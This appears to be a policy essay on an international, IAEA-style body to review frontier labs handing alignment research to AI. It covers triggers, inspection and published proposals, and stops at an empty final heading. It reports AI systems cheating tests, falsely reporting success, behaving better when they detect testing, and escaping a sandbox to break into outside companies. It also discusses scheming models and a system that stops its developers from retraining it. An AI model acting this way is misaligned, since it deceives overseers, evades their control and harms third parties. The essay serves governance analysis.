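# Designing an international body to review decisions to hand alignment work to AI

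## What it means to hand alignment work to AI, and why other countries might want a review

Frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models, now use those models for a growing share of their research. Some of that research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it. A handoff is a decision to let AI systems do alignment research and judge its results, with people no longer checking most of the work. After a handoff, the safety of later AI systems would depend on research that no person had properly examined.

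A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In a handoff, AI would write much of the safety case for its own successor, possibly at the pace of RSI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

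The usual reason given for handing alignment work to AI, set out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that AI labour may speed up capability work enormously, and safety work will fall behind if it still depends on scarce and slow human researchers. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further and treats almost complete reliance on AI as probably the best strategy available to a developer in a great hurry. It also warns that doing this in a hurry "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. One response to these risks would be an international body that reviews a laboratory's case for a handoff.

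### Degrees of handoff

Laboratories can hand over a little alignment work or a lot, and at the low end AI is an assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days. A person had chosen the problem, and anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

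Further along, AI runs experiments that people have chosen. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The "research intern" that OpenAI reported having built by September 2026 is also at about this stage, since OpenAI defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

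The best-known case of AI choosing the experiments comes from alignment research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared findings with one another, and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The 97% figure is misleading on its own, because people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic concedes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

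In the most extreme case, AI judges whether its successor is safe. This exists only as a plan, and no laboratory appears to have reported doing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how it would work. Many copies of one AI system, Agent N, would work with human researchers to align the next system, Agent N+1, and to estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 would go into use and help produce the same estimate for Agent N+2. Over the generations, AI systems would assemble and weigh more of the evidence, and the people involved would come to rely on the AI systems' reports, much as a funding body relies on reports from its grantees.

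Letting an AI judge its successor becomes a full handoff once people stop checking most of its reasoning. Letting AI choose experiments can become one gradually, as people read fewer of the results. A handoff can happen even if a human still signs off at the end. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft for discussion, distinguishes handing off trust, where the AI could do great harm if it chose to and people rely on it not to, from handing off decisions. It illustrates the second with a child king whose Grand Vizier runs the kingdom. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict what the kingdom will do should study the Vizier. A laboratory director who approves every AI recommendation is in much the same position as the king. One commenter on the draft doubted that anybody would ever make a decision that feels like "I'm handing off trust now", which, if true, is a problem for anyone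 designing a body to review such decisions.

### Why alignment results are hard to check

Capability researchers can measure progress with benchmark scores. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. The strongest public model solved around 20% when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and several passed 85% by early 2026. A model cannot fake the ability to fix a bug, but it may be able to fake good behaviour, because capable models often notice that they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview during testing, it found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

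Some alignment work can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that retrain models to remove one known failure at a time, such as deception or compliance with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). The researchers used public benchmarks to judge whether a fix had worked, and chose these failures partly because such benchmarks exist. They contrast these failures with problems that have no agreed test, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. A review body could probably be fairly relaxed about AI doing the benchmarked work.

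The rest of the work is harder to hand over. Bowkis and colleagues call it hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning work that lacks clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their central example is measurement. Researchers can't safely give a very powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does, so they must study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how far the findings apply to the system they care about, with no known answer to check that judgement against.

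Combining the evidence is just as error-prone. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming model one time in ten. All three will miss it together one time in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, but one time in ten if the misses all come from the same blind spot. A safety case that wrongly assumed the misses were unrelated could understate the chance of a joint miss a hundredfold, even if every individual result were correct. Research agents that share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training data are more likely than a mixed group of people to share blind spots.

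Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, so the argument has to be that AI makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train a model by rewarding work that human judges approve of, the remaining errors are the ones human judges tend to miss. Some errors may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. AI could also produce too much work for people to check. Lermen estimates that ten thousand agents would write about ten thousand times more than a thousand full-time researchers could read.

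Much of this is a forecast. Current models fail in cruder ways. On coding tasks deliberately made impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Most sciences would also correct subtler errors in time, as physics eventually dropped the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Alignment researchers may not have that time, because a laboratory that wrongly concludes its next system is safe will deploy it.

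### Why a failure would concern other countries

At present, only the laboratory and, if it takes an interest, the host state (the country with legal authority over the laboratory) have a say in a handoff. Most of the people who would suffer from a bad failure live in other countries. Lermen describes the extreme case of a misaligned system capable enough to stop its developers from retraining it or going back to an earlier model. The effects would not stay within one country. The argument for international review is that people exposed to such a risk should have some say in whether a laboratory takes it, or at least some independent assurance that the evidence is sound. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the extreme case is. Someone who expects failed handoffs to produce bad research that a laboratory can withdraw has much less reason to want other countries involved.

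In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The incident shows that a failure in one company's test can affect organisations that had no part in it, though it is weak evidence about how handoffs fail because the evaluation was not a handoff.

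Disclosure is a separate weakness. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose the takeover.

A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the frontier laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario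 Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By September there were more than 1,300, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signers were about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by one rough count, but a much larger share of senior staff. They asked for preparation for a possible slowdown, but did not call for one yet or mention reviewing handoffs.

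OpenAI's leaders had already gone a little further. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "there should ultimately be an international organization that helps coordinate leading AI efforts", and that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, including slowing frontier development when necessary. In September, Kahn reported, Pachocki argued that laboratories' voluntary safety frameworks should become mandatory, and that auditors, government agencies and international bodies should enforce them. That is close to a call for outside review, but it falls short of proposing a body that would examine a particular handoff.

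As of early December 2026, no such body appears to exist. The closest body in the United Nations system is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 experts assess evidence and write reports for governments, but they have no part in approving what a laboratory does. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

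An international body may not be needed. A capable national regulator has legal powers that an international body would not have on its own, and the United States has shown that it can act. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). An international review would add delay, which could itself be dangerous. Redwood Research guesses that AI systems given a good start could probably manage the risks that follow a handoff with a modest lead over other dangers, perhaps a month. A three-month review would take three times that long. Each additional reviewer might also leak research secrets, or even the model itself by passing on its weights.

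The American interventions, though, concerned who could use finished models. A handoff happens inside the laboratory and need not involve releasing anything. Export controls also serve the host state's own security, but a government that sees itself in a race has reasons to let a risky handoff proceed. A national regulator, however competent, answers to that government. Foreign reviewers would not share the host state's stake in winning, though they might be no better at spotting subtle errors in alignment research, since they have most of the same human blind spots.

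The objection about leaks is partly right, and the best available answer is to limit what reviewers see. They need to judge the evidence, which seldom requires a copy of the model. The objection about delay is harder to answer. Delay reduces safety mainly when a rival keeps going in the meantime, and a purely national review allows this because it holds back only the host state's own laboratories. An international review could impose the same wait on rivals, provided their governments have joined. Not every country would need to join. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin coordinating the pace of development. If either stayed out, the objection about delay would still mostly hold.

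## Deciding which handoffs must come to the body

No review body could look at every use of AI in a laboratory's research, because there is already too much of it. In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its people. The body therefore needs a trigger, meaning a measured condition that obliges a laboratory to submit a handoff for review. It could base the trigger on the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided, the degree of autonomy (who chooses the experiments and who accepts the results), the speed-up in AI progress, or the computing power used.

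Whichever measure the body picks, every laboratory has to apply it in the same way. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

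Both statements can be true. In the November article, RSI means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, a looser definition than AI doing the work itself. Google's figures fit either account. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A review body that asked only whether AI was speeding up the research could have received truthful answers of no in October and yes in November.

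Outside experts disagree in much the same way. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers saw the laboratories' use of AI as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### The share of tasks AI completes unaided

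OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not show what share of OpenAI's research is done by AI. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The average also combines very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

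OpenAI holds the logs, and an AI classifier labels which tasks succeeded. The success rates OpenAI published in September exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them is sensible for a company studying its own productivity but a serious flaw in a trigger for reviewing alignment handoffs. Much alignment work has no agreed test of success, so the tasks reviewers most need to know about would tend to be left out.

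A laboratory could also easily stay under the threshold. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. If "unaided" means no intervention, a single encouraging message from a researcher would make a task count as aided. Delegating many tasks that the agents are bound to fail would also lower the percentage.

### Who chooses the experiments and who accepts the results

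Autonomy is closer to what makes something a handoff. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and intends it to work under human supervision. Whether using it amounts to a handoff depends on what the supervisors actually do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the laboratories allocate their computing power. For the share of research, Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt and people only supervise. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's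 AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. An outside body would want to repeat at least some of that grading itself. A laboratory can also easily stay below a threshold set at AL5 by keeping a nominal supervisor on every task, which keeps everything at AL4.

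People can end up checking very little of what they supervise. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a person. The system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than research errors, so these figures don't show how many alignment results people read. But they suggest that the body should judge supervision by how much people check, and give little weight to whether a supervisor exists.

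It is harder to measure who chooses experiments than who accepts results. OpenAI classifies the text its agents produce by phase of research, and it found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that text in August. This is weak evidence that people are choosing the experiments, because choosing between two experiments takes a sentence, while the code to run them may take thousands of lines. A better measure would be how often people reject or change the experiments a model proposes. If they almost never do, the model is in practice choosing the experiments, even if a person formally approves them.

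### The speed-up in AI progress

The best outside estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, according to The Rundown AI. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this speedup, but had no controlled experiment to confirm it.

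If a review body had set its threshold at a twofold speed-up, nobody could have said whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the interval runs from well below two to well above. The choice of measure also matters. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If the threshold were a threefold speed-up, Anthropic would have to make a submission if the body counted code, but not if it used METR's estimate.

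Staff surveys don't solve this. METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in its February risk report and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

The laboratory also controls the evidence. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A review body could negotiate for more evidence, but it would still have to rely on the laboratory for the history of its unreleased models. A laboratory that wanted to stay below the threshold for review could withhold its strongest model from the benchmarks, or attribute its progress to extra computing power, which might be the correct explanation.

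A more basic problem is that a laboratory could hand over all its alignment research without speeding up capability progress, so this trigger would not be met. If progress does speed up, the measurements show it only after the handoff.

### The computing power used

Computing power is easier to verify than the other three, since a company that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. A computing threshold could work reasonably well for large training runs, but less well for alignment research. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share of computing power does not show how much effort goes into it. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervisors used only about $18,000 of computing, and a threshold low enough to include that project would include almost everything a frontier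 laboratory does.

Laboratories can also shift work from a restricted model to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The allocation to its other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had no review body to avoid, and it published the figures itself. But a laboratory facing a limit on one model could deliberately run its alignment research on a slightly smaller model that falls outside the rule.

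### Thresholds that others have proposed

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds, written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its contributors work at institutions in North America and China, including Redwood Research, Mila, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it is a useful starting point for an international rule.

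Threshold One is the point at which AI agents automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. A laboratory has reached it if losing AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The definition is clear, but testing it directly through layoffs is impractical. The nearest available figure comes from a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team to have frontier agents for three months. Taken at face value, that puts OpenAI fairly close to Threshold One, but the survey question differs from the threshold's definition, and METR's doubts about such surveys apply here too.

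Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define each part:

- "Rapidly" means quickly, for instance within a year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" are enough to disrupt key government institutions or to kill people on the scale of tens of millions.
- "Little computing power" is less than 100 times what developers at the frontier use for training at the time.
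- "Little human help" is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

Under Threshold Two's limit on computing power, a system is more alarming if it needs less computing power to improve itself. An ordinary computing trigger works in the opposite direction, because it applies only above a certain amount of computing power and would exempt such a system.

Neither threshold was meant to trigger an international review. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action", and want developers to disclose catastrophic risks to their home governments, with no international body involved. Both thresholds also concern AI research in general rather than alignment work specifically. Their advice on safety evidence is more relevant to handoffs. They say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess this evidence without a compelling justification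 for trusting those systems. A review body could turn that advice into a trigger by requiring a submission whenever a laboratory begins to rely on AI in this way.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. For alignment work, reviewers taking this approach would look at how a laboratory has divided the work between people and AI, as they would under an autonomy trigger.

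Google already separates two of the candidate measures. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it sets different capability levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it. Google expects the two to appear together, but thinks either one alone may indicate an increase in some of the risks.

### A fictional application

Suppose Larkfield, an invented laboratory, uses its newest model to run alignment experiments. People currently choose the experiments and check every result. Larkfield wants the model to choose the experiments and judge the results, while people check 5% of the results. The findings will go into the safety case for its next model.

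The table applies each trigger to this application. All the numbers are invented, including the thresholds. Alignment makes up 5% of Larkfield's research tasks, and AI currently completes 46% of the tasks in each area unaided.

| Trigger | Line | Before | After | Must Larkfield submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all research tasks AI completes unaided | 50% | 46% | 48% | No |
| Autonomy: share of alignment results that no person checks | 50% | 0% | 95% | Yes |
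| Speed-up in AI progress | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| Share of computing power used for alignment experiments | 10% | 2% | 3% | No |

Alignment is such a small part of Larkfield's research that handing over nearly all of it moves the company-wide share by about two percentage points. The body could lower the threshold for that share to 47%, but it would also receive submissions from laboratories whose agents had merely become better at writing code. A computing threshold of 3% would have the same problem. Only the autonomy trigger distinguishes Larkfield's plan from ordinary automation.

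The case would be less straightforward if Larkfield never applied. Suppose the model produces 50 alignment results a month and a small team checks all of them. As the model improves, its output grows by about 28% a month, reaching 1,000 results a month after a year. The team still checks 50, which is now 5% of the results, the same share as in the application, but nobody at Larkfield ever decided to check less.

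The share of results that people check could fall quickly. In November OpenAI reported an elevenfold increase in the time its agents run each day, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. If people had been checking every result, and the number of results had also grown elevenfold while the number checked stayed the same, the share checked would have fallen from 100% to about 9%. This is only an illustration, because running time is a poor guide to the number of useful results.

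A rule that laboratories must submit any decision to hand over alignment work would never apply to this version of Larkfield, because it makes no such decision. A rule about sudden changes, such as a monthly fall of more than 25 percentage points in the share of results checked, would not apply either, because the largest fall is 22 points, in the first month. The company-wide share of unaided tasks rises slowly to 48%, and the measures of speed-up and computing power hardly move. A fixed threshold for the share of unchecked results would apply, provided that Larkfield had to report the share every month. The share would pass a 50% threshold in the third month.

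Waiting for complete automation would be a mistake for similar reasons. METR criticized Anthropic's February case partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A trigger set at AL5 would not cover that possibility either.

Larkfield could still evade the autonomy trigger. It could count a glance at a summary as a check, or have people check only the easy results. If the body exempted work with agreed benchmarks, Larkfield could classify its difficult research as such work. It could also pay a contractor to run the experiments. The rules would therefore have to define a check as something like examining the underlying data with the power to reject the result, require checks on randomly chosen results, and cover any outside work that the safety case relies on.

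Someone other than Larkfield would also need to see the logs. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and such evaluators could do the counting. They could still use the other three measures as warnings. If agent-workdays per researcher triple while the number of people checking results stays the same, the evaluators have good reason to ask for the logs early.

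The threshold for review is mostly a matter of judgement. No published evidence shows, for example, that a laboratory becomes unsafe when the share of its alignment results checked by people falls from 60% to 40%. The body would probably do best to start with a strict threshold that applies only to results a safety case depends on, and relax it if most submissions turn out to be routine.

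## Building the body as an inspectorate on the model of the IAEA

The most familiar proposal for examining laboratories' submitted handoffs is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has sent out inspectors since 1962, so its record gives a fairly good idea of what such a body can and can't do.

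### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A state starts by declaring the design of each facility and the amount, location and form of the nuclear material there.

Inspectors then visit the facility and compare it with the records. They count items such as fuel assemblies, take samples for analysis, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The opening stock, plus what came in and minus what went out, should equal what the inspectors find. They also collect environmental samples, because traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal work that the state did not declare.

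The stocktake never balances perfectly in a plant that handles powders and liquids, so the agency needs to know how large a gap matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also gives conversion times, or how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready.

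| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The shorter the conversion time, the sooner inspectors have to notice that material is missing. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At each facility, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity, either all at once or in small amounts over the accounting period.

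If a state has also accepted the additional protocol, a set of extra powers dating from 1997, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or work anywhere in the country.

According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors who find a breach report it to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member countries vote on whether the state has failed to comply. If they find that it has, the Board should call on the state to correct the breach and must report the case to the UN Security Council, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023). The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help. The Security Council or individual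 governments decide on anything harsher, such as sanctions.

### Applying the steps to a handoff

Larkfield, the invented laboratory, wants its newest model to choose alignment experiments and judge the results. Its declaration would list its data centres, chips, models and training runs, along with every alignment result and the name of anyone who checked it. Inspectors could verify much of this. Chips are physical objects that appear in purchase records, and their power use shows up in electricity bills. Inspectors could also compare cryptographic fingerprints of the model weights to check that Larkfield's model is the one outside evaluators tested.

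Random sampling would work too. Suppose Larkfield declares that people checked all 1,000 of last month's results, but nobody looked at 50 of them. Inspectors who examine 14 results at random have about an even chance of picking at least one of the 50. If they examine 59, the chance is about 95%. This assumes that they can recognise an unchecked result, perhaps by asking the supposed checker to explain the data.

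Some ways of cheating the inspectors would resemble those used to hide nuclear material. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might hide a diversion, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, and replacing fuel assemblies with dummies. Similarly, Larkfield could borrow researchers from other teams to check results in the week of an inspection, or show the inspectors a better-behaved model than the one it uses. The IAEA also looks for protracted diversion, in which a state removes a little material at a time. A gradual drift into a handoff is much the same problem, and inspectors could catch it in the same way, by adding up the unchecked results over a year.

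The comparison fails on the most important question, whether the model is trustworthy enough to judge alignment research. A model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas plutonium weighs the same with or without an inspector watching. There is also no equivalent of the 8 kilograms, because physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody can say how many unchecked alignment results, or how much deception in tests, would make a catastrophe possible. An inspectorate could establish that Larkfield's safety case describes real experiments on the right model, but alignment researchers would still have to judge whether those experiments justify the handoff.

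Safeguards also look for breaches that have already happened, while a handoff review should take place before the handoff. The procedure for approving nuclear projects in the IAEA's Statute, which the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, is a closer match. A country that wants the agency's help with a project must explain its purpose and extent. The agency may send experts to examine the project, and the Board decides whether to approve it. The agency has some leverage because the country wants fuel or equipment. A review body would have no such leverage over Larkfield unless governments gave it control over something laboratories need, most obviously advanced chips.

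### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

The most detailed comparison is Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), which takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Krawec assessed 24 of the agency's tools by how technically complex an AI version would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools at length.

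She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Laboratories already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, and they could add reports of incidents and misuse. She gives the lowest rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. This inventory would be the counterpart of the lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA.

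A review body would want roughly the reverse of this order. The easiest tool to copy relies on public information, and a handoff inside a laboratory may leave almost none. The inventory is closest to real safeguards, but it requires an international authority that does not yet exist. None of the three tools would show whether a model is trustworthy.

Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing a state's declarations, inspectors' findings, and information from outside sources. This is probably the most useful idea for a review body, but if Larkfield writes the declaration and also produces the logs that inspectors use to check it, agreement between the two proves little. The body would need some evidence that Larkfield does not control, such as records from a cloud provider or testimony from staff.

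### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists the UN Secretary-General and the Pope among the idea's early supporters, but says that nobody offered a substantive proposal at the time.

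Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, tries to supply one. His scheme starts with national regulators. A company planning a training run above a threshold, at the time about 10²⁶ operations, would submit something like a safety case and might eventually need approval before starting. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, monitor whether companies follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the NPT, would stop countries that don't meet the agency's standards from importing the most advanced chips. (The fourth institution in the paper is a joint project by the United States and its allies to build frontier AI.)

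The threat to withhold chips could be quite powerful. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear-related good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

The scheme fits handoffs less well because it concentrates on training runs, and a laboratory may hand over alignment work months after training, when it starts using the finished model. Belfield also thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, because of general antagonism, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to export controls. Nobody outside China would then review a Chinese handoff, and the objection that review merely helps rivals would still hold.

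Progress could also be slow. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have one in 2040, about twelve years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Belfield's answer is to start with easy checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and add inspections later.

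The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a much stricter regime. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. An Executive Council, at first just those two countries, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The rules for a training run would depend on its size:

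- Nobody could carry out a run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

Any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

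The upper limit is a hundredth of Belfield's threshold, and some existing models exceed it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A fixed limit would also weaken over time, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold a year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations now. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Coalition members would enforce the ban through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers.

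The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several conditions for lifting them. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems in their field over several years, and there would have to be an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Controls on misuse and proliferation would have to be strong, and further development would take place in a cautious project under global monitoring. A credible safety case could help to meet these conditions, but no single laboratory's case would be enough, because most of the conditions concern the whole field.

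The draft also addresses handoffs, in reply to the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could automate alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are today, but they still call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the hard problems, that more capable systems are more likely to be misaligned, and that it would be hard to justify confidence that either was aligned or under control.

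But the agreement would not necessarily prevent a handoff. It lets people keep using existing models, and inspectors would mainly check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. If Larkfield used an existing model to judge alignment research, the inspectors would see chips running an old model. Scher and colleagues intended the halt to come before any AI could automate AI research. They acknowledge that once such a system exists, governments would need to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so anyone adapting the draft today would probably have to add those measures.

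### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

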